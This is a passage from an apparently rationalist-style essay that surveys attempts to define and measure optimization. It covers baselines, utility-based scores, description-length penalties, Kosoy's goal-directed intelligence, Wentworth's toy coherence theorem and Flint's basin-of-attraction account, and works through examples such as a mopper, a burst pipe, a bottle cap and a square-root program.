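This helps us name the ordering first. Stockfish's earlier games show that it tends to win, so we can score today's game on an ordering chosen without using today's result. But stability isn't unique to optimizers. Last year's burst pipes flooded kitchens, and we could learn from them an ordering with floods at the top before the next pipe bursts. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considered a ball that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. One could turn those frequencies into a utility function for the ball. But the commenter admitted that using a system's typical behaviour to define its utility function and then measuring the system against that function "gets a bit circular".

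We can avoid the circularity by using an evaluator's ordering, such as the household's. The household can see that the floor is clean without knowing what the mopper wants. But the score then measures how useful the system is to the evaluator rather than how well it optimizes. A skilled burglar who empties a house without waking anyone scores close to zero by the owner's ordering.

The opposite error is to treat an object as an optimizer because it scores highly. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms would be a car, and only a small fraction of the possible cars would suit a driver as well, so the Corolla scores an enormous number of bits by drivers' standards. It doesn't follow that a parked Corolla is optimizing anything. Yudkowsky calls it an "optimized" object, one that owes its quality to designers who had to find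 one of those few arrangements. A high score by an evaluator's ordering can therefore be good evidence of an optimizer somewhere in an object's history, even if the object isn't one itself.

Sometimes we don't know the ultimate ordering but can still name part of it in advance. Suppose we found alien machinery in space whose cables carried huge currents and turned out to be flexible superconductors that worked at high temperatures. We wouldn't know what the electricity was for, but carrying current without loss is useful for many purposes, so we could rank cables by how well they do it and conclude that somebody had optimized these. This works because we had the ranking long before we found the machine. It helps less with natural selection or a rolling ball, where we have no such stock of engineering problems to draw on. Like the Corolla, the cables are evidence of an optimizer but are not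 optimizers themselves.

### Compared with what?

Even after we agree on an ordering, the score needs a baseline. Yudkowsky describes his as how surprised you would be by the outcome if you believed there were no optimization processes around. This could mean several things, which give very different scores.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, you are visiting an unfamiliar city and a friend drives you to the airport. As with Kasparov's games, you can predict the result but not the steps. Suppose there are ten junctions with three ways to go at each, and only one route gets you there in time. If the baseline is a driver who turns at random, the chance of taking that route is one in 59,049, so your friend scores nearly 16 bits. If the baseline is your friend's absence, the score depends on what would have happened instead. You might have been stuck at the house, or you might have taken a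 taxi and arrived just as early, in which case your friend scores next to nothing.

The third option is to use your own expectations as the baseline. But you expect to reach the airport, because you know that your friend is trying to get you there. If you put the probability at 95 per cent, arriving counts as less than a tenth of a bit of optimization. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, points out that the baseline therefore can't be what the observer actually believes. The observer has to forget that the friend is a competent driver while remembering everything else, including the map and the car. This is often easy to do informally, but Demski suspects that a general procedure for it would have to contain an "agency detector", because the observer must work out which part of the world is the agent before forgetting it. He concludes that the measure is more a way to check agents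 we have already found than a way to find them.

The same circularity now affects the baseline instead of the ordering, because defining the baseline as "no optimization processes around" requires already knowing which processes are optimization processes.

Replacing the observer's beliefs with an experiment helps in some cases. One of the replies to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines a robot that tidies rooms. Without the robot, the room has one chance in 2,048 of being tidy, so a tidy room gives the robot a score of 11 bits. Garrett Baker had objected that on a measure of this kind, the more we learn about a system's inner workings, the less it optimizes, and that if we knew everything, nothing would be an optimizer. The reply is that the score compares what happens with what would have happened without the robot, so it doesn't come from uncertainty about the robot. If we became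 more certain that the room would have stayed untidy, the score would rise. To avoid relying on a hypothetical, we can set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in it only once.

The reply answers Baker's objection for the robot, but nobody can rerun the history of life without natural selection. Even for the robot, we must decide what counts as the same outcome with and without it, as Armstrong noticed in 2012. If the outcome is "a tidy room with a robot in it", it has no chance of happening without the robot, so the robot would score infinitely many bits just by being there. We have to describe the outcomes coarsely enough to leave the system out, as "a tidy room" does.

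The baseline also decides two of the three test cases. In the discussion of *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), someone remarked that a clock optimizes keeping time and a rock optimizes lying around. Compared with other inert objects, the rock in its box gets no bits for lying there, since they would have done the same. Compared with a mouse, it might get several. If the bottom of the valley takes up a thousandth of its width, a ball that comes to rest there scores about 10 bits compared with a ball that stays wherever chance puts it, and none compared with any other ball that rolls. When Stockfish beats a strong opponent, it scores very highly compared with random legal moves, which almost never win, but only 1 bit compared with a program that wins half the time. Yudkowsky observes that people often take human competence as the baseline without noticing, so a solution any person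 would find obvious seems to show no intelligence.

None of these baselines is wrong. They answer different questions, and a score means little until somebody says which one it uses.

### Measures that use utilities

Even with an agreed baseline, a measure based on ranks ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Armstrong complained in *How to measure optimisation power* that an AI's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only slightly better. A commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem, which leaves little room for improvement. That reply is reasonable when outcomes are certain, but ignoring the size of an improvement is a bigger problem when chance is involved.

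Armstrong's later example has eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7. Reaching the outcome worth 6 scores 2 bits. A coin toss between the outcomes worth 7 and 4 scores either 3 bits or 1, so it also averages 2. If the top utility is raised from 7 to ten trillion, the toss becomes far better than a certain 6, but the scores stay the same because the ranks do.

In November 2012, Alex Altair's *Mathematical measures of optimization power* tried to base the measure on how fast expected utility is changing at a given moment. Altair wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls, and wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth. He noted that these requirements seemed to conflict, and tentatively proposed dividing the rate of change by the absolute value of expected utility. If expected utility is 10 and rises by 1 an hour,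 the score is 0.1. But adding 90 to every utility lowers the score to 0.01 without affecting any choice. *What is optimization power, formally?* called the attempt promising but inconclusive, and also reported finding no definition in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Altair later returned to orderings in *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, which describes his "absolute optimization", a measure in bits of how high the current state ranks. In his view, only agents need utility functions, because they have to choose between uncertain prospects, while optimization is just the state moving up an ordering. He also thinks Yudkowsky's bits measure how much optimization is happening but don't define it, just as objects have length but "thing with length" doesn't define an object. This is a sensible way to read the measure, but the definition still needs an ordering from somewhere.

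*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to keep utilities in the score. Its first measure uses the fraction of the baseline's expected utility, counted from the worst outcome upwards, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With the household's utilities of 10, 6, 3 and 0, the clean floor accounts for 10/19 of the total and scores 0.93 bits. But the result depends on the worst outcome, even if it can't happen. If we add "the house burns down", with a utility of minus a million and a probability of zero, the clean floor scores almost exactly 2 bits. The post says that such additions can make the score arbitrarily low. Here the score rises instead, to what it was when only ranks counted, but an impossible outcome shouldn't change it in either direction.

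The post also considers John Wentworth's idea of assigning each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power *u*, where *u* is the outcome's utility. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome. This is mathematically correct, but the number of bits saved is just the utility gained. With the household's utilities, the mopper saves 1.65 bits. If the household multiplied all its utilities by ten, its preferences would stay the same, but the mopper would save 16.5 bits.

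In August 2023 a follow-up tried to settle what a good measure could look like. It sets out six formal requirements for a score that depends on *p*₀, *p*ₛ and *u*:

1. The score varies continuously with all three.
2. Multiplying *u* by a positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding a constant to *u* doesn't change it either.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same under *p*ₛ as under *p*₀.
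5. Of two systems with the same baseline, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher score.
6. If a system behaves like one system with probability λ and like another with probability 1 − λ, its score is the corresponding average of theirs.

A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird", so that it tells us something expected utility does not.

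If we exclude utility functions that rate every outcome the same, the first six requirements hold if and only if the score is the expected value, under *p*ₛ, of a utility function *v* that is equivalent to *u* and averages zero on the baseline. "Equivalent" means that *v* is *u* multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The multiplier may depend continuously on the baseline and on *u*, but it can't depend on *p*ₛ. In the proof, requirement 6 makes the score an average of numbers attached to outcomes, and requirement 5 makes those numbers rank all gambles exactly as *u* does. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the numbers can then differ from *u* only by a positive multiplier and a constant, and requirement 4 fixes the constant.

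For example, we could divide the rise in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The mopper would score 1.65/10, or 0.165, and the leaking pipe −0.165. These scores are usable, but they are only expected utility in different units. The authors take the result as moderately strong evidence, though not strict proof, that no measure meets all seven requirements, because a cleverly chosen multiplier might still be interesting.

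Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over *p*ₛ, meets requirements 2, 3 and 6 and fails the others. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. A system that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A system that gets the best or the worst with equal probability has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher score, 0.79 bits.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, presented in the follow-up, gives up requirement 6. It scores a system by the smallest change to the baseline that would do at least as well as the system did. The size of a change is its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far apart two distributions are. The mopper changes the kitchen's probabilities by 0.18 bits, but a different change of only 0.14 bits would have given the household the same average utility, so the mopper scores 0.14 and the other 0.04 bits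 were wasted. When a system makes things worse, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest change that would restore the original average. This seems the most attractive of the utility-based measures because, unlike the chi-squared score in the previous section, it gives no credit for change that doesn't affect average utility.

### The bottle cap and the liver

All these measures take a standard and a baseline as given. Under some definitions, a system optimizes something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, published two counterexamples to any such definition. Neither needs a contrived ordering or an odd baseline.

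The first, which he credits to Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. If the cap were missing, loose or had a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill. If an uncapped bottle in a rucksack has one chance in 2,048 of keeping its water, the cap scores the same 11 bits as the tidying robot. But Filan denies that the cap is optimizing for water in the bottle. He says it is just a rigid object, and the optimizer was whoever designed it to keep water in.

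Filan doesn't think this example is decisive, because Yudkowsky also requires that the system have no simpler description that leaves out optimization, and a cap can be described more simply as a rigid object of a certain shape. So his second example is more complicated: his own liver. If it were absent or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning money. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make his bank balance much higher, so by this standard it is close to optimal. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance, and more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion. Filan explains the connection with money through evolution, which produced the liver because it helps people survive and reproduce, and people who are alive can earn money.

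A commenter suggested an amendment under which a system that raises some quantity far above the baseline is *downstream from* an optimizer of that quantity. This handles the cap well, since a designer wanted the water to stay in. Filan agreed that the point was important but didn't think the amendment worked. Without natural selection or the earth's crust there would be far fewer Holiday Inns, so both would have to be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. His liver would likewise be downstream from an optimizer of his income. The commenter then added that the system must be causally downstream, meaning that the optimizer helped to bring it about. This excludes the earth's crust, which no hotel company made, but the commenter accepted that there are probably further conditions to find.

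One could also accept that the cap is a very simple optimizer. This does little harm, since the cap is at least meant to keep water in. The liver is harder to accept, because the same reasoning makes it an optimizer of whatever its owner does. If the mopper had no liver, nobody would be mopping, so by the household's ordering the liver does about as well as the mopper. We wanted a definition that distinguishes the two, and this one doesn't, even though the household named its ordering in advance and everyone agreed on the baseline.

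Filan hopes for a definition that refers to a system's inner workings, which a later section considers. A commenter in the discussion suggested looking at intermediate effects. The liver affects the bank balance only by affecting health, so it is better to think of it as optimizing health. But it affects health only through particular chemical changes, so by the same reasoning it would be better still to think of it as optimizing those. To stop this regress, the commenter proposed a penalty for complicated goals. Without one, we could only say that the liver optimizes for exactly the physical effects it has.

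## Restricting which orderings count

Sometimes nobody can name the ordering beforehand, as with natural selection or an alien machine. Another repair still lets the observer choose an ordering after the fact, but limits or penalizes the choice. Some limit is necessary because the notion of an ordering alone excludes very little. *Order-theoretic optimization*, which describes optimization as movement up an ordering of states, requires only that any two states can be compared and that the ranking is transitive (if *a* is below *b* and *b* is below *c*, then *a* is below *c*). Four outcomes have 24 such rankings without ties, and ten outcomes have 3,628,800.

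### Charging for the ordering

Orderings chosen after the fact tend to have long descriptions. "Cleaner floors are better" is short, but describing an ordering that puts one particular string of 30 coin flips at the top requires specifying the string. We could correct for this by subtracting the length of the ordering's description, in bits, from the optimization power.

*Measuring Optimization Power* outlines the idea that a message telling you what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten your description of what you then observe by more than the message's own length. Yudkowsky compares this to a business transaction in which you spend some of your evidence on inferring the target and some on inferring the power, and must gain more from the remaining evidence than you spent.

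To set the prices, we need a code that gives each ordering a string of 0s and 1s. The code should be prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 qualify, but adding 11 would spoil the code, because 110 begins with it. If ordering *i* has a codeword of *K*ᵢ bits, a prefix-free code satisfies Kraft's inequality:

Σ 2^(−*K*ᵢ) ≤ 1.

This is because if you flip a fair coin until the results spell a codeword, the chance of spelling a particular codeword of *K* bits is 2^(−*K*). You can spell only one codeword per run, so these chances can't add up to more than 1. For the four codewords above, they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The inequality means that only a few orderings can have short names.

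We can now calculate how often chance alone would beat the price:

1. For a single ordering, the chance that the baseline yields *b* bits or more is at most 2^(−*b*), as the previous section showed.
2. The chance that it yields at least *m* bits more than the ordering costs is therefore at most 2^(−*K*ᵢ−*m*).
3. The chance that this happens for at least one ordering is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 2^(−*m*) · Σ 2^(−*K*ᵢ) ≤ 2^(−*m*).

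An observer can therefore look at the outcome first and then pick, from all the orderings the code can describe, the one that gives the largest profit. The probability of getting a profit of 20 bits by chance is still at most one in a million. There is no such limit when the choice of orderings is unrestricted.

Suppose there are about a million equally likely, numbered outcomes. Whichever one happens, it scores about 20 bits under the ordering that puts it alone at the top. But describing that ordering typically takes about 20 bits for the outcome's number, plus a few more to say that it comes first, so nothing is left after subtracting the length of the description. Some outcomes, such as 30 heads in a row, are exceptions. That outcome scores 30 bits under the ordering "the more heads, the better", which might take 10 bits to describe, leaving 20. This seems right, because few people would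 attribute 30 heads in a row to luck.

Subtracting the bits needed to specify the ordering rules out luck, but it doesn't rule out other things that aren't optimization, such as a coin with two heads. A single burst pipe scores 2 bits for flooding a kitchen, and specifying one of the four outcomes takes 2 bits, so its net score is zero. But if twenty burst pipes flood twenty kitchens and we rank the results by the number of floods, the pipes score 40 bits. Specifying the ordering still takes only slightly more than 2, so their net score is high. The subtraction also can't separate the mopper from the mopper's liver, since we would judge both by the same ordering and subtract the same number of bits.

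The simplest ordering, which ranks every outcome equally, does no harm here because its score is zero, which can't offset even a one-bit penalty.

### When the goal is shorter than the behaviour

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, uses a similar penalty in her definition of "goal-directed intelligence". The definition applies to policies, so it has to exclude reward functions that only reward following the policy. Kosoy points out that a policy can also be made to look goal-directed by supposing that the agent expects any other behaviour to end in disaster. Her definition therefore applies the penalty to both the goal and the beliefs.

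A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function *U* and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility satisfies

*K*(π′) ≥ *K*(*U*) + *D*(ζ) + *g*.

Here *K* is the length of the shortest description, and *D*(ζ) is the number of bits by which the beliefs differ from a standard set that favours simple environments. The formula means that anything that does the job equally well must take at least *g* more bits to describe than the goal and the beliefs together.

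A utility function that rewards exactly the twitches of the creature that just twitches is about as long as the policy of twitching that way, so *g* is about zero. Someone objected to Kosoy that one can always turn a policy into a reward function that is only slightly longer. She answered that this isn't good enough, because the goal has to be much shorter than the policy. The constant utility function also fails, because every policy does equally well on it, including the shortest.

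With unlimited time, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every line to its end. Perfect play therefore takes hardly more bits to describe than the rules, which are short, even though good chess programs are long. For this reason, Kosoy also has a version that counts the time and memory a program uses, both when it runs and when someone prepares it. She counts time by its logarithm, so a search through a billion positions could add about 30 bits. This version can give Stockfish credit for winning within the time it has.

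Kosoy remarks that if we fix the goal and the beliefs and ignore computing resources, her measure is essentially Yudkowsky's. We can see this by treating the policy as the outcome and giving each policy a baseline weight of 2^(−*K*). The shortest policies dominate the total weight, so the optimization power is roughly the length of the shortest policy that does equally well. Subtracting the description length of the goal and the beliefs gives *g*.

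The measure is still a score minus a penalty, but the baseline now consists of simple programs instead of random results. This resolves the twenty-pipes example, because twenty floods are very improbable if we draw floors at random, but "let the water out" is one of the first programs anyone would write. The change also addresses the objection that pressing one button could earn an enormous score, since the policy of pressing it is short.

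This seems to be the best form of the charge. Its main drawback is that it needs a policy, with actions and observations, and it isn't obvious what those are for natural selection or a ball. Someone has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin before applying the definition.

### Describing the outcome instead

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, measures the description length of the outcome rather than the goal. He gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility, so an efficient code gives better outcomes shorter descriptions. With the household's utilities, a clean floor takes 0.10 bits to describe, a dirty one 4.10, a wet one 7.10 and a flooded one 10.10.

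Outcomes take 5.35 bits on average to describe under random handling and 3.70 with the mopper. Wentworth divides such averages into the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the probabilities behind the code. Random handling has 2 bits of entropy and a divergence of 3.35 bits, while the mopper has about 1.85 bits of each. Most of the mopper's improvement therefore comes from bringing the kitchen closer to the probabilities in the household's code, and only a little from making it more predictable. Similarly, builders who turn a pile of timber into a house make the site easier to describe in a code that assigns houses a high probability.

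The equivalence is exact, at least when there are finitely many outcomes, but it doesn't limit the choice of ordering. Every utility function has its own code, so for the pipe we can choose a code that gives flooded floors a short description. In the discussion of a later post by Wentworth, *A simple toy coherence theorem*, one commenter concluded that "everything is an optimizer relative to some encoding scheme", which is the original objection with codes in place of orderings.

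We can answer it by counting the length of the code as well. *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)* explains the standard method in statistics, which adds the length of a model to the length of the data under that model. An example from a commenter on Wentworth's post shows how much this can matter. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and somebody hates a random quarter of them. Getting the world into one of the others reduces its description from 100 bits to about 99.58. The commenter used this to show that the saving can be tiny even when the outcome matters a lot. But a list of the states this person hates would also take about 10³⁰ bits, so if we count the list, avoiding those states could never make the total description shorter.

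### Short in which language?

These description lengths all depend on the language. By the invariance theorem, description lengths in any two programming languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. That constant can be arbitrarily large, though people often cite the theorem as a reason not to worry about the choice of language. For example, one could design a language in which the string "0" stands for an absurd ordering and every other ordering takes at least a million bits.

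For a large system the constant may not matter much, because the scores are much larger. The kitchen's score is at most 2 bits, and even a translator of a hundred bits would be far larger than that. The result in small cases therefore depends on the choice of language.

Other measures based on simplicity have the same problem. Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by how well it does across environments, with more weight on simple ones. Hibbard (2008) showed that their measure needs a constraint on the underlying machine to be unbiased. Kosoy notes that in some languages the best agent by their measure just repeats one action forever, because the weights favor environments where any other action leads to an inescapable hell. Her own measure changes only by a constant between languages, which is an improvement but still doesn't help with a case like a kitchen. *The Minimum Description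 Length Principle (MDL)* likewise gives the choice of coding scheme as one reason to doubt the method it explains.

The calculation with Kraft's inequality holds in every language, provided that we choose the language before we see the outcome. If we choose it afterwards, we can pick one in which today's flood is "0", and the definition becomes a tautology again. We therefore still have to fix something in advance, but the penalty lets us fix one language for all systems instead of a separate ordering for each. Languages already in use, such as Python, are fairly safe because nobody designed them to give short descriptions to the outcomes we are judging.

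No general method finds the shortest description of an ordering, but we can penalize it by the length of the shortest description we have found. If a shorter one exists, the penalty is too large, which only makes the test stricter than it needs to be.

### Preferences and mistakes

So far the charge of tautology has applied to what systems achieve. Because people also fail, finding out what they want requires separating their preferences from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether favoring simple explanations could do this.

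They divide a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. They also suppose that the observer already knows the policy π perfectly, so that more watching can't help. Any pair with *p*(*R*) = π fits the facts, and some of these pairs are absurd:

- a planner that follows π whatever the rewards are, with a reward of zero for everything;
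- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous rewards made negative.

These absurd pairs are also among the simplest that fit. We can recover π from any fitting pair by applying *p* to *R*, so no pair can be much simpler than π, and each absurd pair takes only a few extra lines to construct from π. A realistic account of a person needs more lines. For example, it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to take a side where cultures, or the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational. This part of the argument is mostly qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann state its conclusion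 as a conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann's point about reversed preferences doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any pair that fits, reversing both the planner and the reward function gives another pair that fits and is about equally simple. The mopper may want a clean floor and be reasonably good at getting one, or may want a flood and reliably choose the wrong means. They argue that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational, to reject the second explanation. They add that people must already share some of these assumptions, since we judge each other's motives all the time and often agree.

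This result is less damaging to a definition of optimization than to a theory of what people want, because the weak definition has no planner that we could adjust. The mopper raises average utility by the household's numbers and lowers it by the reversed numbers, so the mopper makes an improvement only by the household's numbers.

The drawback is that we can't use the definition to identify failure. Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses the sign in a chess program's evaluation of positions, so the program now searches for moves that lose. Judged by its results, it optimizes for losing. We might prefer to call it a program for winning that has a bug, but "lose" takes no longer to describe than "win", so penalizing long descriptions doesn't favor that interpretation.

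### Letting only the end count

Another restriction limits what utility may depend on. As an earlier section showed, any behaviour maximizes some utility function over whole histories. Such a function can be short, such as "never use your little finger". In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) show that utility over distant end states is different.

In their setting, a system sees the current state at each step and takes an action, which determines the next state. Only the state at the final time *T* has any value. Their theorem is that some policies are optimal only when all final states have the same value, in which case every policy is optimal.

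Each minute, a robot in one of three rooms, A, B or C, can move to either of the others or stay where it is, and it always stays. When it starts in A, staying is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B and C. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so always staying is optimal only if all three rooms are worth the same.

The general proof works backwards from the end. Write *V*(*S*, *t*) for the value of being in state *S* at time *t*:

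*V*(*S*, *t*) = the largest *V*(*S*′, *t* + 1) among the states *S*′ that the system can reach next.

A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest value. Suppose that from one state it moves to X when it could have moved to Y, and from another state, at the same time step, it moves to Y when it could have moved to X. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must have equal value, and so must the final states it reaches from them. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only when they all have the same value. Otherwise, it is optimal for some unequal values. For example, a robot that goes to A from A or B, but stays in C if it starts there, is optimal if A and C are worth 1 and B is worth 0.

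The theorem would fail if every step could carry a reward, because we could then reward the robot for staying put. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. Some arrangement of charges will produce any field, but the field in empty space has to obey stricter rules. In the comments, Wentworth allowed a few rewards along the way, provided that long stretches have none.

### From best to better

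The theorem is about doing the best, while the weak definition requires only doing better. Limiting utility to end states doesn't alone keep the weak definition from being a tautology, because the earlier proof with a baseline applies to end states as it does to any other outcomes. The theorem is informative because one set of values has to fit what the policy does from different starting points.

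We can make the same demand of "better". Suppose random behaviour leaves the robot in each room equally often, wherever it starts. Staying put improves on this from A only if A is worth more than the average of the three rooms, and the same goes for B and C. Three rooms can't all be worth more than their own average, so the robot that stays put fails. In general, a robot with a definite destination for each starting room passes exactly when there is a room where it never ends up. If there is one, we can give it the value 0 and the others 1. If there isn't, the robot ends up in the least valuable room from at least one start, and that room can't be worth more than the average. So requiring a system to do better from every start, by one ordering of end states, excludes systems that never bring different starts to the same end state. The next section develops this idea.

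### What an end state may contain

How well this restriction works depends on how we describe the end states. A commenter on the toy theorem imagined two doors and two prize rooms. A visitor who comes in at the front goes straight ahead into room A, and one who comes in at the side goes straight ahead into room B, though each could have reached either room. If only the rooms count, these choices are inconsistent. But if "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different end states, we can give 3 points for going straight, and both visitors do as well as possible.

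Another commenter made the point more generally. If the system always starts from the same place and no two routes lead to the same end, then every route is the best way to reach its end. Wentworth answered, "Technically correct." In the real world, the laws of physics may preserve a trace of everything, so a wish never to use one's little finger could be equivalent to an extremely complicated wish about the positions and speeds of air molecules in 2050. The commenter regarded this as a technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many routes lead to the same end.

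The penalty for description length gives a better reason to dismiss the wish about the finger. The wish is short when stated as a rule about histories, but then it isn't about an end state. It can be restated as a wish about air molecules, which is about an end state, but that description would take more pages than anyone could print. Each restriction rules out the version that the other allows, so a definition that uses one should probably use both.

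The theorem has limits that its authors admit. It assumes that the system sees the whole state and knows exactly what each action will do, and the proof fails if the system sees only part of the state. It also proves less than people usually want from coherence arguments. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies, meaning strategies that leave them worse off than they had to be. The toy theorem doesn't show this either, because it starts with values over final states and identifies which policies they could justify.

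A more awkward problem is that people care about more than how things end. Someone who dances for an hour and finishes where they started may have done exactly what they wanted, and someone who keeps a promise may care about keeping it rather than any later state of the world. If only distant ends count, these people aren't optimizing, however skilled or determined they are. That is tolerable in a definition of steering the distant future, but the original list counted people as optimizers without requiring them to steer the distant future.

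The test cases also show how much the verdict depends on the set-up. The ball passes because it ends at the bottom of the valley wherever on the side it starts. The rock fails, like the robot that stays put, if we say that it could have moved anywhere in its box, but if it could only stay where it was, staying is trivially the best it could do. The burst pipe passes without this difficulty, because flooded floors are an end state that takes only a few bits to describe, and the pipe produces them whether the floor was clean, dirty or wet to begin with. It keeps flooding them until somebody turns off the stopcock, and then does nothing to turn the water back on.

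## Reaching the same result despite disturbance

The mopper copes with interference better than the burst pipe does. If somebody opens the stopcock during the mopping, the mopper closes it, dries the floor again and ends up with much the same floor as before. This suggests defining an optimizing system as one that reaches the same kind of result after a disturbance. Even if the observer names the result only after seeing it, many systems will fail this test, because most things don't return to their earlier course once disturbed.

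Flint made this into a definition in *The ground of optimization*. An optimizing system, in his sense, tends towards a small set of states (the target set) from any starting state in a larger set (the basin of attraction), despite perturbations along the way. The system includes everything involved, so in one of his examples it is a sealed chamber with builders, food, timber and a blueprint inside. If we leave the chamber alone, a house will appear. If we pull down a wall, the builders will put it up again. But if we scramble the atoms until there are no builders left, the system is outside its basin and no house appears.

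The builders and the house belong to one system, so we don't have to decide which part does the optimizing. Flint compares asking whether Filan's liver is the optimizer to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

Flint describes several ways optimizing systems differ. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb and how large they can be. Another is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part being optimized, which is clear for a robot moving a vase but not for a growing tree. Systems also differ in retargetability, which is whether a microscopic change could give them a different target set and leave them as robust as before. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no such change will generally make a ball roll to a different place. The tree is an intermediate case, because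 growing leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

### A program that corrects itself

Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate *x* = 1 and tries to reduce (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² = 2. At each step it calculates the slope of this function, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and moves the estimate downhill by a thousandth of that amount:

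*x*′ = *x* − 0.004*x*(*x*² − 2).

The first step takes the estimate from 1 to 1.004. Close to the root, each step removes 1.6 per cent of the remaining error. After about 1,300 steps, the slope is so near zero that the program stops.

We can use a debugger to overwrite the estimate while the program is running. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if we did this to an important variable. This one continues from the new number, and if we change the estimate to 5, it returns the same answer to eight decimal places.

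Flint writes that the starting estimate can be any number whatsoever, but with this step size that isn't quite right:

| New estimate | Next estimate | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.54 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 15 | 1.62 | √2 |
| 20 | −11.84 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42 | √2 |
| 30 | −77.76 | nowhere, because the numbers keep growing |
| 0 | none | 0, because the slope there is zero |

We can find where the basin ends by writing the rule as *x*′ = *x*(1.008 − 0.004*x*²). A large estimate gets closer to zero only if the factor in parentheses lies between −1 and 1, which requires *x*² < 502. An estimate more than √502 (about 22.4) from zero jumps across zero and lands farther away than it began, and each later jump takes it farther still. From 30 it goes to −77.76, then to about 1,802, and a few steps later the numbers are too large for the computer.

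The code determines this basin, so an observer who says that it contains every number is mistaken. An observer who proposes an after-the-fact ordering can't be mistaken in this way, because the ordering was made to fit. The observer still chooses the target set here, but the arithmetic then determines whether the program recovers from a given change. If the estimate is changed to −1, the program recovers if either root counts as the target, but not if only √2 does.

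The program is much less robust to other changes. If we overwrite the step size with 0.2, each step near the root multiplies the error by −2.2, so the estimate can no longer settle there. If we change the 2 in the slope formula to a 3, the program finds the square root of 3 just as reliably, so it is easy to retarget.

### With and without a robot

A ball in a valley also meets the definition. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and it still gets there if we move it or change its speed on the way. But a wall across the slope would stop it, and if we replaced the ball with a cube, the cube would stay where it was.

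Flint then adds a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the wall, so the ball now reaches the bottom despite perturbations that would otherwise have stopped it. He concludes that systems differ in how robust they are, with no sharp line between those that optimize and those that don't. But the robot also adds new weaknesses. For example, reversing the sign of one calculation could make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley instead of the lowest.

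Stockfish passes too. Its target set is the set of positions in which it has won, and each of its opponent's moves is a perturbation. If we replaced the position halfway through a game, the program would start playing for a win from the new one. Its basin has limits, since it would probably lose to a strong opponent if we took away its queen.

Flint's main example of a system that doesn't optimize is a billiard table with the balls in motion. If we nudge one ball, collisions spread the effect to the others and the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so he finds no target set that they tend towards. A satellite also doesn't qualify, because a push puts it in a new orbit and it doesn't tend to return to the old one.

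### Can any end state be the target?

The tautology came up again in the comments on Flint's essay. Some commenters wanted to replace the target set with a utility function. Flint answered that every system would then count as optimizing, because we can always find an ordering that fits what it does. Another commenter asked whether the target set had the same problem, since one could say of any system that the states it ended up in were its target. Flint replied that most systems don't tend towards any small set of states once we disturb them. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that the set has to be small, because otherwise it could include every direction in which the system might fly off.

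Let *f* map each starting state to the system's end state, and let *B* be the proposed basin. The target set must include every state in *f*(*B*), the set of end states that the system reaches from *B*. An observer who chooses the target after the fact can add states to this set but can't leave any out. If the number of states is finite, *f*(*B*) is smaller than *B* only if at least two starting states in *B* lead to the same end state. If every starting state leads to a different end state, the system therefore can't meet the requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin, whatever target the observer proposes.

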